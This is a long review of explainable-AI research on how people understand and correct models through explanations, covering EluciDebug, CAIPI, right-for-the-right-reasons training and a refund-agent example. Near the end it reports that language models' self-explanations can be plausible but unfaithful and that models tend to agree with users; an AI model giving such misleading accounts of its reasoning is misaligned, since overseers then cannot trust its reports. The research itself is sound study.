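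Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people to find out how these mistakes arise. The participants saw explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. When an explanation did not answer a question, they usually invented a theory of how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that. For example, one chart showed how an applicant's score would change if a single factor changed. All nine mistook the shape or steepness of the curve for a measure of the factor's importance.

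More information did not reliably correct users' misunderstandings. The researchers showed users three explanations side by side, which together could answer every question. Users tended to settle on the explanation they liked best, and either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already thought.

The researchers then tested a remedy on 316 people online. Participants given an explanation and a short description of it recognised only 28.7 per cent of the questions it could not answer for one kind of explanation, and 16.4 per cent for another. The figures rose to 49.7 and 34.3 per cent when a chatbot had previously told participants what the explanation could not establish, and to 65.7 and 60.6 per cent when it had also given them a second explanation that did answer their question.

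Participants took the test without the chatbot, so they had learned something from using it. Some may only have learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But those who had used the full version also did about 13 percentage points better on the questions answerable from the explanation, so more frequent "cannot tell" answers can't be the whole effect.

The remedy would be hard to apply to the refund agent. The researchers had written descriptions of what each kind of explanation can and cannot show, and the chatbot drew on these. Nobody has such a description of what a language model left out of a particular explanation. Even for conventional methods, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues consider it impractical to list every omission, because the list would overwhelm people (*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*).

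Knowing exactly what is missing may not be enough either. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to make simulated hiring decisions with advice from a language model. In the second half, participants could see each candidate's rating for personality fit, an important factor, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it.

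Participants agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3 per cent when they also saw a brief version of its reasoning, and 81.7 per cent when they saw a long version. They also made less use of the personality rating, which only they knew, when they saw the reasoning. The rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one.

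These effects are modest, and the AI was missing information rather than leaving reasons out of its explanation. But its reasoning swayed participants even though they knew exactly which factor it lacked. The refund agent's manager doesn't know what the agent's explanation leaves out.

### How much detail people can use

People often say they want more detail. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people used an AI system to mark brief arousals in sleep recordings, then said how much explanation they preferred. Six chose a medium level of detail, two chose a detailed explanation and none chose a brief one.

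Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, found a similar preference among 32 people who read about the data used to train AI systems. Compared with summaries, detailed explanations increased people's trust and their sense of understanding. People preferred them even though they took more mental effort. The effort was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a 7-point scale.

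It is less clear whether detail improves actual understanding. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* describes an experiment on house prices in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from longer explanations. This seems to conflict with the 2013 result, but there the flow chart and the extra listeners gave people new kinds of information about the recommender, whereas a longer formula only adds more terms to combine. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that user studies often find conflicting effects of explanations on trust, understanding and performance.

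Feeling that they understand a system can increase people's trust in it, whether or not that feeling is justified. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts that explained an AI system's decisions, with or without a commentary by a language model. The commentary increased both their trust in the system and their sense of understanding it, and the two gains were closely linked. People rated their own trust and understanding, so the results don't show whether they actually understood the system better.

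In a second paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) recognise this danger in their own results, warning that detailed explanations may lead people to overestimate how well they understand a system. They had tried to measure real understanding by having participants criticise the systems, but the criticisms were hard to mark because people could defend different conclusions from the same facts. They also noticed that people read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, and even a complete explanation is of little use to someone who skips the relevant part.

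One common way to handle the drawbacks of detail is progressive disclosure, showing a summary first and revealing more on request. In a 2013 paper, Kulesza and colleagues reported that participants seldom consulted the flow chart, but half of those who did later described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet. They therefore proposed a similar approach that would let people move from why one song was recommended to the general process when they wanted to.

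When Anik and Bunt tested progressive disclosure, it did not reliably reduce mental effort. People felt they learned more, but their trust and sense of understanding hardly changed.

Progressive disclosure also has a drawback for someone correcting an agent, though this experiment did not test it. The user decides which sections to open based on the summary. If the refund agent's summary mentions only the age of the purchase, the manager has little reason to open a section about the wording of the customer's message. A safer summary would list every factor that could change the correction and leave only the details for later.

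## EluciDebug, where the explanation is also the control

The music recommender experiments measured what people learned from explanations, but participants could not correct the system by editing them. Kulesza and colleagues made this possible in EluciDebug, a prototype they described in 2015. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. It explains its sorting with an accurate chart of the words it relies on, and users correct it by editing that chart. If sound and complete explanations help people correct a system, the benefit should be easiest to see in EluciDebug.

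### Eight principles

The 2010 paper that proposed explanatory debugging stated no principles for it. In 2011, Kulesza and colleagues gave four principles for their earlier email sorter: users should be able to see and change its logic and its current predictions, explanations should not hide or oversimplify its reasoning, the learning method should be explainable, and it should act on corrections.

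The 2015 paper by Kulesza and colleagues expanded these to eight. The first four concern the system's explanations, and the last four concern the user's corrections. "Be iterative" appears in the published paper but not in the accepted manuscript in City, University of London's repository.

| Principle | What it asks of the designer | How EluciDebug follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Be iterative | Let users build their understanding in small steps | Explanations are brief, and pointing at a word brings up more detail |
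| Be sound | Don't explain the model as if it were simpler than it is | The explanation of a prediction covers every term that affects it |
| Be complete | Leave out nothing important about the model | A chart lists every word the classifier uses |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep explanations understandable and engaging | The classifier starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Let users make corrections in the explanation itself | Users add, remove and adjust words in the chart |
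| Be reversible | Let users take back a harmful change | Users can undo any number of changes to the chart |
| Always honour user feedback | Don't let the system appear to ignore a correction | The classifier adopts each change at once, and later training doesn't dilute it |
| Show incremental changes | Make even small effects visible | Arrows mark rises and falls in confidence, and a grey background marks changed predictions |

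The researchers wanted explanations to be actionable because people ignore explanations when they can't see a benefit. A user who can make the correction in the explanation doesn't have to work out how to express it elsewhere in the program. The rule about honouring feedback came partly from a study of learning thermostats, which found that people stop giving feedback to a device that seems to ignore it. This finding is a reason to expect users to make more corrections, but it doesn't suggest that the corrections will be better. The rule also carries further risks in an agent that acts for other people.

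The researchers' evidence that explanations should be sound was weak. They cited their AuPair experiment as showing that people with better mental models had better control of the system, but that experiment measured control by users' own ratings and found only slight relationships. They also argued that people distrust the least sound explanations and so pay less attention to them, but that is not an argument against a false explanation that people find convincing.

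Completeness conflicts with "don't overwhelm." The earlier email sorter's chart showed about 6,000 words, and users struggled to choose among them. For EluciDebug, the researchers shortened the chart by starting the classifier with only the ten words that best separate the two folders in its training messages. In a preliminary test, increasing the number to 50 did not improve the predictions.

EluciDebug also has a separate explanation for each prediction. A word cloud shows which folder each word in the message counts towards and how strongly, and a bar graph shows the sizes of the folders. Users can't edit this explanation because it contains only the words in one message. They make corrections in the full chart instead.

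### How dragging a bar changes the classifier

EluciDebug uses a form of naive Bayes that counts a repeated word each time it occurs. A folder's score is its share of the training messages multiplied by the probabilities of the words in the new message.

In this form of naive Bayes, a word missing from the message has no effect, so EluciDebug's explanations can leave out missing words and still be complete. The earlier prototypes also treated missing words as evidence, which people found hard to follow. A participant in the 2010 study told Kulesza and colleagues that the explanations of missing words were "very confusing and provided no help".

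The classifier calculates the probability of a word in a folder as follows:

> probability of the word = (word's smoothing value + word's count) ÷ (sum of all smoothing values + sum of all counts)

The count is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing value, normally 1, is added to this count. Without it, a word that had never occurred in the hockey folder would have a probability of zero there, and one such word would make the whole product zero, however strongly the rest of the message pointed to hockey.

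EluciDebug applies users' corrections through the smoothing value. When a user drags a word's hockey bar upwards, the program raises that word's smoothing value for hockey, as if the word had appeared more often in hockey messages.

Suppose the classifier knows ten words, has counted 100 word occurrences in each folder, and gives every word a smoothing value of 1. The denominator is then 10 + 100 = 110 for both folders. "Player" has occurred 10 times in each, so its probability is 11/110 in both and the word favours neither. A user who thinks "player" suggests hockey drags its hockey bar up, which raises the smoothing value from 1 to 12. The word's probability becomes 22/121 in the hockey folder and stays at 11/110 in the baseball folder. It now favours hockey by a ratio of 1.82 to 1, as the user wanted.

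The correction also lowers the hockey probability of each of the other nine words by one eleventh, because raising one smoothing value by 11 raises the denominator of the hockey fraction from 110 to 121.

| Word | Count in hockey | Count in baseball | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| canadian | 9 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| season | 20 | 19 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

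The user asked only for "player" to count more towards hockey, but the change also made "Canadian" weaker evidence for hockey. "Season" now favours baseball instead of hockey, so if the folders are the same size, a message in which it is the only known word moves from hockey to baseball. The effect grows with the length of the message. If a message contains five known words other than "player", the evidence for hockey falls by 38 per cent.

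EluciDebug marks the moved message in grey and attributes the change to the user's last action. That makes the side effect visible, but to understand it the user would have to know that the probabilities in a folder always add up to 1.

EluciDebug also stops later training from weakening the correction. Suppose the user files more messages and every count doubles. If the smoothing value for "player" stayed at 12, the user's contribution would shrink from 12 parts in 22 to 12 in 32. EluciDebug instead doubles all the smoothing values, raising the one for "player" to 24, so the probability remains 22/121.

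Each bar represents a number in the classifier, so the chart is as sound after the correction as before it. But a sound chart doesn't guarantee that the classifier will sort messages better with the new number than with the old one.

### Half an hour of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The messages came from two online discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball, so the correct label for every message was known. The 2011 study had no such labels because its participants sorted strangers' office email and had to guess where much of it belonged.

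The classifier started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty participants used the full version of EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only label messages as hockey or baseball. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of messages assigned to a folder that actually belong there. Recall is the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier found.

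| Average per person | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | 0 |
| F1 of the classifier they worked on | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when retrained on their labels with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

By the end of the session, people with the full version had better classifiers and had gained about twice as much accuracy per action. This average favours people who take fewer actions, because later labels tend to add less than early ones, but the result held when the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions.

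The ranking reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on each person's labels, using every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group reached 0.94 and the full-version group 0.87. The labels-only group had labelled almost four times as many messages in the same half hour.

These figures suggest that keeping the chart short lowered the classifiers' scores considerably. Trained on the same labels, the labels-only group's classifiers scored 0.77 with ten words and 0.94 with the full vocabulary. The preliminary test had found no benefit from using up to 50 words, but it did not cover the much larger vocabulary of the retrained classifiers. EluciDebug's explanation could be both complete and short only because the classifier ignored most of the available evidence.

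In the full-version group, the retrained classifiers didn't use any of the changes people had made to the words, yet scored slightly higher (0.87) than the classifiers people had corrected by hand (0.85). The researchers didn't test this difference, which may be chance. But people's word corrections seem to have improved accuracy no more than letting the classifier use every word.

The researchers concluded that each label from the full-version group was usually more useful than one from the other group. Seeing which words the classifier relied on may also have helped people choose which messages to label. If so, an explanation can improve corrections even when nobody edits it.

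Having an explanation to edit may also distract people from labelling messages, which is a simpler way to correct the system. Three people with the full version labelled no messages, whereas everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. The researchers suggested that such systems might need to emphasise how useful labels can be.

### Understanding the part they could change

After the session, participants took a test on an imaginary classifier that had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis. They said which topic it would assign to each of 12 new messages and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in marked the reasons. Four answers depended on an obvious word, four on an unexpected word that happened to be in the training messages, and four on the sizes of the folders.

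Both groups did well on obvious words, with averages of 7.3 and 6.7 out of 8. The main difference was in the unexpected words, where the full-version group scored 6.8 and the labels-only group 2.8. Knowing that classifiers pick up accidental associations is useful because it helps a person spot one that shouldn't be there. But the full-version group could read the unexpected words from a chart of important words during the test, so their higher score may come from looking words up rather than from learning.

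Both groups did poorly on questions about folder size, which can decide a prediction. If the hockey folder holds 30 messages and the baseball folder 10, a message whose words favour baseball by two to one still goes to hockey, by three to two. EluciDebug explained this beside every prediction with a graph and a short text, but the full-version group averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on these questions, compared with 0.6 for the other group. Most people in each group answered none of them correctly.

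Kulesza and colleagues thought the explanation had either failed to convey the point or failed to attract attention. The experiment's design may have contributed, because the folders started out equal in size, so size made no difference at first. The editable chart also had no bar for folder size. People may have learned about words because they spent half an hour changing them, and skipped the folder graph because they could do nothing with it. One experiment can't settle this, but it does show that users can fail to understand something a system explains truthfully on the same screen.

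People who understood the classifier better tended to produce more accurate ones, but the correlation was weak (.28) and was calculated across both groups together. The full version gave people both higher test scores and better classifiers, and this alone could produce a correlation even if understanding made no difference to anyone's corrections.

### Which part of the package helped?

The two versions of EluciDebug differed in too many ways for the experiment to show whether soundness or completeness produced the benefit. One group had explanations, a way to edit words, and indicators of what each edit had changed, and the other had none of these. Word editing might have produced the whole benefit. A group that could type in important words without seeing any explanation would have helped separate the effect of editing from that of the explanations. A group whose chart omitted some words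 or displayed false weights would also have helped.

People rated the full version 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 for the labels-only version, and did not report a heavier workload. Several people in the labels-only group asked for explanations without knowing that the other group had them, and one complained of not knowing "what it was basing its predictions off of". These comments are good evidence that people want explanations, but an explanation people want may not improve their corrections.

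The 2010 study of the transcript-sorting program comes closer to isolating the effect of information, because all four versions accepted the same kinds of correction. One version added the program's confidence and the balance of its predictions, another added explanations of missing words and a count of the segments each rule could affect, and a third added all four kinds of information. Only the first of these did significantly better than label changes alone.

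The version with all four additions did not significantly improve accuracy, even though it included both displays from the successful version. Kulesza and colleagues suggested that so much information may have confused people into making harmful corrections. They did not report directly testing the two versions against each other, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, the result does not support the idea that a more complete explanation always leads to better corrections.

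Even the helpful displays influenced people in ways the researchers had not intended. The confidence display was a pie chart of the program's estimated probability for each category. One participant used it to settle doubtful cases, and another said, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program." The balance display made a third participant want to even out the categories, whether or not the transcript justified it.

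In these cases, true information about the program changed people's view of the right answer. This undermines correction, which depends on the user judging independently of the system. If the refund agent reported that it was 90 per cent confident in a refusal, the manager might drop a justified objection.

### Sensible corrections with bad results

Kulesza and colleagues' fuller 2011 analysis of the 11 student pairs and their bar-chart email sorter helps explain why corrections go wrong. The second most common obstacle, after choosing a word or message, was working out how a change to one word affected the sorter's other predictions, which accounted for 28 per cent of the obstacles. One pair made "resume" a required word for a folder, saw no effect, and asked, "Why didn't it change it?"

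Practice didn't help within the 40-minute session, as people ran into obstacles just as often at the end as at the start. Difficulties in choosing a word also tended to repeat, with 19 per cent followed directly by another of the same kind. Pairs who were less confident in their computer skills beforehand met more obstacles, though this is tentative because there were only 11 pairs.

A few changes by a user sometimes misfiled dozens of messages. The researchers describe a "popularity effect", in which the folder with the most messages attracts nearly everything else. Suppose a user begins by filing many messages under "Systems". The sorter learns broad criteria for that folder, but it has few examples for the others, so its criteria for them are narrow. The user then adjusts a word to move a message into one of the small folders. This can make the criteria for that folder even narrower, so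 that the sorter sends almost all the remaining mail to "Systems".

In this case the user is right about the word and the chart is accurate. The correction makes the sorter worse because of how the learning method handles folders of uneven size, which no single bar shows. Participants who worked on one folder at a time, a natural way to tidy a mailbox, triggered the effect repeatedly. EluciDebug's experiment tested this weakness less because it used only two folders, which started out equal in size. But its participants understood folder size poorly, which suggests that they would have had trouble diagnosing the problem.

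The 2011 study also recorded what people wanted to know when they got stuck. Most often, in 42 per cent of requests, they wanted advice on how to fix the sorter: which words to change, by how much, and what would happen if they did. Questions about why the sorter behaved as it did came second. A sound and complete explanation answers these "why" questions. It answers questions about how to fix the sorter only if the user can work out the consequences of a change, and hardly anyone can do that with thousands of interacting words.

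EluciDebug partly met this need. As a user typed a word, it displayed how many messages contained that word, so the user could see whether adding it was likely to matter. After each change, it also showed whether the number of correctly sorted messages in each folder had gone up or down. The program could count a message as correct only if the user had labelled it, so this figure was a test against the user's own judgement rather than an explanation. Someone who had labelled a few dozen varied messages could use the figure to spot a harmful correction and then undo it, even without understanding why it had failed.

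## Correcting explanations of models that cannot be read directly

A user who drags a bar in EluciDebug changes a number that the classifier uses. Deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations, offer users no comparable control. *LIMEADE* (2020) contrasts them with transparent models such as linear classifiers, for which researchers already had ways to incorporate a user's advice about particular features.

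Researchers usually explain a deep network by running a separate program that approximates its behaviour in terms a person can read. The user corrects the approximation, and another procedure converts that correction into something the network can learn from. A user who is right about the fault may still fail to fix it if the explanation or the conversion is inaccurate.

### Approximating a network's reasons

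LIME is a popular program for explaining models' predictions. To explain why a network assigned a message to a topic, it removes words from the message at random, records how the network's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It shows the user the words with the largest weights. The sum describes how the network treats variations of that one message and may not apply to other messages.

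Another method uses input gradients, which measure how much the network's output would change if each part of the input changed very slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (*Right for the Right Reasons*, 2017) consider these explanations necessarily faithful, though the gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes.

Ross and colleagues also found a case where LIME missed features that the network used. They joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that a network could classify the combined examples using either. The network's accuracy was 92 per cent with all the measurements and 81 per cent without the four iris ones, so it evidently relied on the iris measurements. But LIME identified only one feature as important, and it came from the tumour records. The researchers suspected that LIME works poorly on continuous measurements. On long documents, LIME's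 explanations also left out many words that the gradients picked out.

LIME can also give different explanations for the same prediction, because it samples at random. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) ran it ten times and kept the components that appeared most often. This makes the explanation more stable, but it can still be wrong.

In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) warn that correcting an unfaithful explanation can waste the user's effort and teach the network nothing useful.

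### Turning a correction into training examples

Explanatory interactive learning extends explanatory debugging to models that people can't read. Teso and Kersting introduced it with a method called CAIPI, which works with any classifier and any program that explains single predictions. CAIPI repeats these steps until the user runs out of time or the classifier is good enough:

1. CAIPI trains the classifier on the examples that have labels.
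2. It picks an informative unlabelled case, typically one the classifier is unsure about.
3. The classifier predicts a label, and LIME explains the prediction.
4. The user corrects the label, or marks parts of the explanation as irrelevant.
5. CAIPI adds the labelled case to the training examples, along with new examples that it makes from the user's marks.

What the user has to supply depends on the case:

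| Case | Prediction | Explanation | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Right | Right | Nothing |
| Wrong for the wrong reasons | Wrong | Assumed wrong | The correct label |
| Right for the wrong reasons | Right | Wrong | The parts that should not have counted |

A "wrong" explanation here is one that reveals a bad reason. Such an explanation may still be sound, and correcting it only makes sense if it is.

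Suppose a network recognises a wolf in a photograph because of the snow behind it, and the user marks the snow as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the photograph several times, replaces the snow with random pixels, and labels every copy "wolf". The network then learns to give the same answer whatever the background. If the user marks three parts and the designer has chosen five copies for each, CAIPI adds 15 examples.

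The user can only mark what the explanation shows, so its completeness limits which faults they can correct. The designer decides in advance how many components LIME may display. If it displays six words and the fault lies in a seventh, the user cannot mark the seventh.

CAIPI also ignores the user's view of the reasons when the prediction is wrong. If a refund classifier wrongly refused a customer because of their English, the manager could change the label to "approve" but could not object to the reason. Teso and Kersting hold that a wrong prediction necessarily has a wrong explanation. This is doubtful, because a classifier could rely on a proper factor, such as the age of the purchase, and still set the wrong cutoff.

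### Penalising the wrong reasons

Labels alone can't always reveal a model's fault. Ross and colleagues cite a model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma had better outcomes in the hospital's records because they had received better care.

To correct such faults, Ross and colleagues changed how the network trains. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Their loss has three parts:

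> loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × size of the weights

The "right answers" part is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and the last part is a standard way to discourage large weights. The "right reasons" part is new. The user marks features of particular examples as irrelevant, and the network incurs a penalty if its output is sensitive to them:

> right reasons = sum, over all marked features, of (gradient of the summed log probabilities of the labels)²

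Suppose a classifier uses two features to decide whether to grant a refund. The first is 1 for an old purchase and −1 for a recent one. The second is 1 if the customer's English is non-standard and −1 if it is standard. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and refuses the refund with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).

In the shop's past decisions, old purchases and non-standard English always occurred together, and the shop refused those requests. The table compares three classifiers that fit these decisions equally well. The manager has marked the customer's English as irrelevant. The gradient for that feature is (1 − 2 × 0.881) × the English weight, or −0.762 times that weight. The losses are for one decision, with λ₁ set to 1, and don't include the size of the weights.

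| Weight on age | Weight on English | Right answers | Right reasons | Loss | Chance of refusing an old purchase described in standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.580 | 0.707 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 2.320 | 2.447 | 12% |

The past decisions alone give no reason to prefer any of the three classifiers, but adding the manager's mark makes training favour the one that uses only the age.

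The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. The usual method is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on examples held back from training, but those examples may contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" parts of the training loss are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the classifier does no better than guessing.

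The penalty discourages the network from using a feature but doesn't forbid it. Ross and colleagues chose this because people's marks may be imprecise. The manager therefore can't be sure the network has fully adopted the correction, whereas EluciDebug applies each change exactly.

The correction may also improve the explanation more than the network. Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, so a network could in principle become insensitive to small changes in a feature around each training example and still respond to large ones. The explanation would then no longer show the fault, although the network still had it. Changing the feature and running the network again is a better way to check such a correction than looking at the explanation again.

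### Tests with planted clues

Much of the evidence comes from data in which researchers planted a misleading clue. Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the patch's shade revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network's test accuracy was 96 per cent on the original images and 55 per cent on the patched ones. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant and applied the penalty, accuracy returned to its original level.

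Teso and Kersting did the same with pictures of clothing. The network scored 48 per cent without corrections and 82 per cent when they added one corrective copy of every training image. With more copies it reached 85 per cent, about the same as with the penalty.

These corrections were simulated and perfect. The researchers had placed the clue themselves, so they knew where it was and marked it in every training image. The results show that a network can learn from such corrections, but not that a person would find the clue or mark it reliably.

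A real user would want to mark far fewer examples. Ross and colleagues tested how few were needed, using small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules. The network consistently learned the same rule. To make it switch to the other, they had to mark roughly 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the total, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

The same correction can also affect models differently. When Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on this problem, it barely changed a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but it clearly steered a similar classifier designed to rely on only a few. A user who understood the fault and marked it correctly would have succeeded only with the second classifier.

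Ross and colleagues also have a method for when nobody knows what to mark. They train one network, then train another with a penalty for relying on whatever the first relied on most, and so on. On the digits with patches, the second network matched the original accuracy. A person would still have to choose among the networks, but comparing several sets of reasons may be easier than spotting what is wrong with one.

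### Diseased leaves and the gel beneath them

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, studied a misleading clue that no one had deliberately added to the data. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using 2,410 samples of leaf discs on a nutrient gel. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. It was 99 per cent accurate, which seemed too high for so difficult a task.

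The researchers made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, and grouped similar maps. For infected leaves, the network relied mainly on the gel, which reflected light differently from the gel under healthy leaves. It did not use the disease spots even when they were visible.

A plant physiologist studied the network's predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers therefore marked everything except the leaf in every image and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. The new heat maps showed the network using the leaf, often the disease spots.

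| Images used to test the hyperspectral network | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The tests with a replaced background are the best evidence that the correction worked, because they don't depend on the heat maps. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the heat maps, so good heat maps were partly a result of that choice.

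Accuracy on the original images fell because the network could no longer rely on the gel. Someone who judged the correction by that accuracy alone would have rejected it.

The correction failed on a second network, which used ordinary colour images. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background completely. They suggested that the hyperspectral network could stop relying on the gel more easily because it mainly used wavelengths that the colour images lacked. People may therefore be unable to remove a fault they have correctly identified if the network has too little other information to use.

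This is stronger evidence than a planted clue provides, because an expert was judging a real fault. But the expert supplied one general rule, and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes both the explanations and the feedback are faithful.

### Faults without a location

In the leaf experiment, the researchers could mark the irrelevant part of each image, but many faults don't correspond to a region that can be marked. Teso and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights a red sports car. The map doesn't show whether the network responded to a car, a sports car or the colour red, so the user doesn't know what to correct.

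The problem is worse for text, where Schramowski and colleagues found right and wrong reasons harder to define. In the refund example, an explanation might highlight the customer's whole message. The manager can't mark the message as irrelevant, because the words that reveal the customer's non-standard English also describe what is wrong with the purchase.

One answer is to build networks that first identify concepts a person can name and then decide from those alone. The manager could then tell the network to ignore "non-standard English" but keep "faulty item". Teso and colleagues warn that the concepts may be wrong or incomplete, and that such errors are hard to spot. If the network's concept of a faulty item depended partly on how customers write, their writing would still influence its decisions after the manager's correction.

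### Do real users give good corrections?

In the first experiments on explanatory interactive learning, people watched a classifier learn and answered questions about their trust in it, but none of them corrected an explanation. Teso and Kersting questioned 17 students, and Schramowski and colleagues surveyed 106 people.

More recent evidence on the quality of people's corrections is encouraging. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, 2025) reports two studies, with 713 people in total, that tested whether the order in which people saw correct and wrong explanations distorted their feedback. The feedback was generally satisfactory, and order had only a small and inconsistent effect on it. Order also had a limited effect on how often people agreed with the model, but only within a session.

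*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study with a real robot arm that learns from demonstrations. Before a person demonstrates a movement, an explanation names a feature the robot has not learned properly. In one task the feature concerned a human, and in another a laptop. The researchers ensured that the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tests how well people use a sound explanation, not whether they would notice an unsound one.

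### Cases that make a system look good

Even if every explanation is sound, a system that chooses which cases to show the user, as CAIPI does, may choose none that reveal its faults. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this narrative bias in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*.

They demonstrated the problem with artificial data: 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. A classifier trained on about ten points recognised only a few clusters and confidently labelled everything else blue. Because the system queried points where the classifier's confidence was low, it kept choosing points around those few clusters. The classifier soon did well there, so a user who saw only those predictions and explanations would think it worked everywhere.

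The refund agent's manager could be misled in the same way. If the agent confidently refuses refunds to customers who write in non-standard English, a system that shows the manager only the cases the agent is unsure about will leave out those refusals.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing the user a summary of the whole classifier and letting the user choose which cases to label. In their test, the summary divided the data into ten groups and gave the classifier's typical prediction for each. A simulated user picked the group with the most errors and supplied a misclassified point from it. With the same number of labels, this produced a much better classifier than letting the system choose. The advantage shrank when the simulated user chose groups more randomly, as someone who misunderstood the summary might.

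The simulated user had an unrealistic advantage because it always knew which points the classifier had misclassified. A summary can also be too coarse. If customers with non-standard English are a small part of every group, no group's typical prediction will show how the agent treats them.

Xuan and colleagues found in their interviews that a better explanation does not necessarily undo the impression left by an earlier one. It may be safer to show people the summary before any single case.

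### Sensible changes that do not help

Another objection is that people may make a system worse by improving the part they can see. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with 25 people with machine learning experience. Each worked on a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. It was trained on 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases.

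Participants considered 56 of the most informative words and phrases, one at a time. For each, they saw ten short examples of its use and the classifier's F1 score with and without it, then decided whether to keep it. The classifier retrained after every removal. On average, participants removed 28.

Participants saw scores calculated from 100 reviews. On those reviews, the average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 other reviews it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is fair to conclude that the changes did not help, even though the scores participants saw had improved on average.

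The likely cause is overfitting, which means adapting a model to accidental features of a few examples. Removing a word might correct two or three of the 100 reviews by chance. Users of EluciDebug run the same risk if they keep making changes to raise its count of correctly sorted messages. A remedy is to set aside some labelled examples and use them only for a final check.

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with three datasets, three kinds of classifier and several strategies for choosing words. Overall, the changes had no reliable benefit. They tended to help when the classifier had few training examples and to do harm when it had thousands.

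These results show a risk of local corrections. They are not evidence against explanations, because participants saw scores and examples but no account of how the classifier reached its decisions, and Wu and colleagues accept that explanations might have led to better choices. The classifier also applied every removal in full. Wu and colleagues suggest treating people's changes as uncertain evidence instead of commands, which is close to what Ross and colleagues' penalty does. This conflicts with the principle of always honouring feedback, since a system that limits the effect of users' mistakes will sometimes also limit the effect of a correction that is right.

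The film review classifier also had no planted fault, and participants were adjusting a program that already worked fairly well. The corrections to the digit and leaf networks, by contrast, removed a clue that would have failed outside the training data. A correction can improve a model much more when the user knows something that can't be learned from the data.

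## How sound and complete language models' explanations of themselves are

LIME and input gradients explain a network from outside, using methods that researchers can examine. When a language model explains itself, nobody specifies how it should arrive at the explanation. There is also no agreed list of the model's parts to check the explanation against, as there was for EluciDebug's classifier.

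Training makes the problem worse. Developers train language models partly on ratings of their responses, and raters can see whether an explanation is clear and agreeable but not whether it is true of the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues link the high plausibility of self-explanations to this kind of training, which favours coherent and helpful text, and to models' tendency to agree with users, neither of which makes an explanation more faithful.

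Researchers therefore test self-explanations indirectly. They compare a model's explanation of its decisions with how it behaves when the input changes, or compare an agent's report of its work with a log of its actions.

### Scoring an explanation by what it helps predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

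> gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

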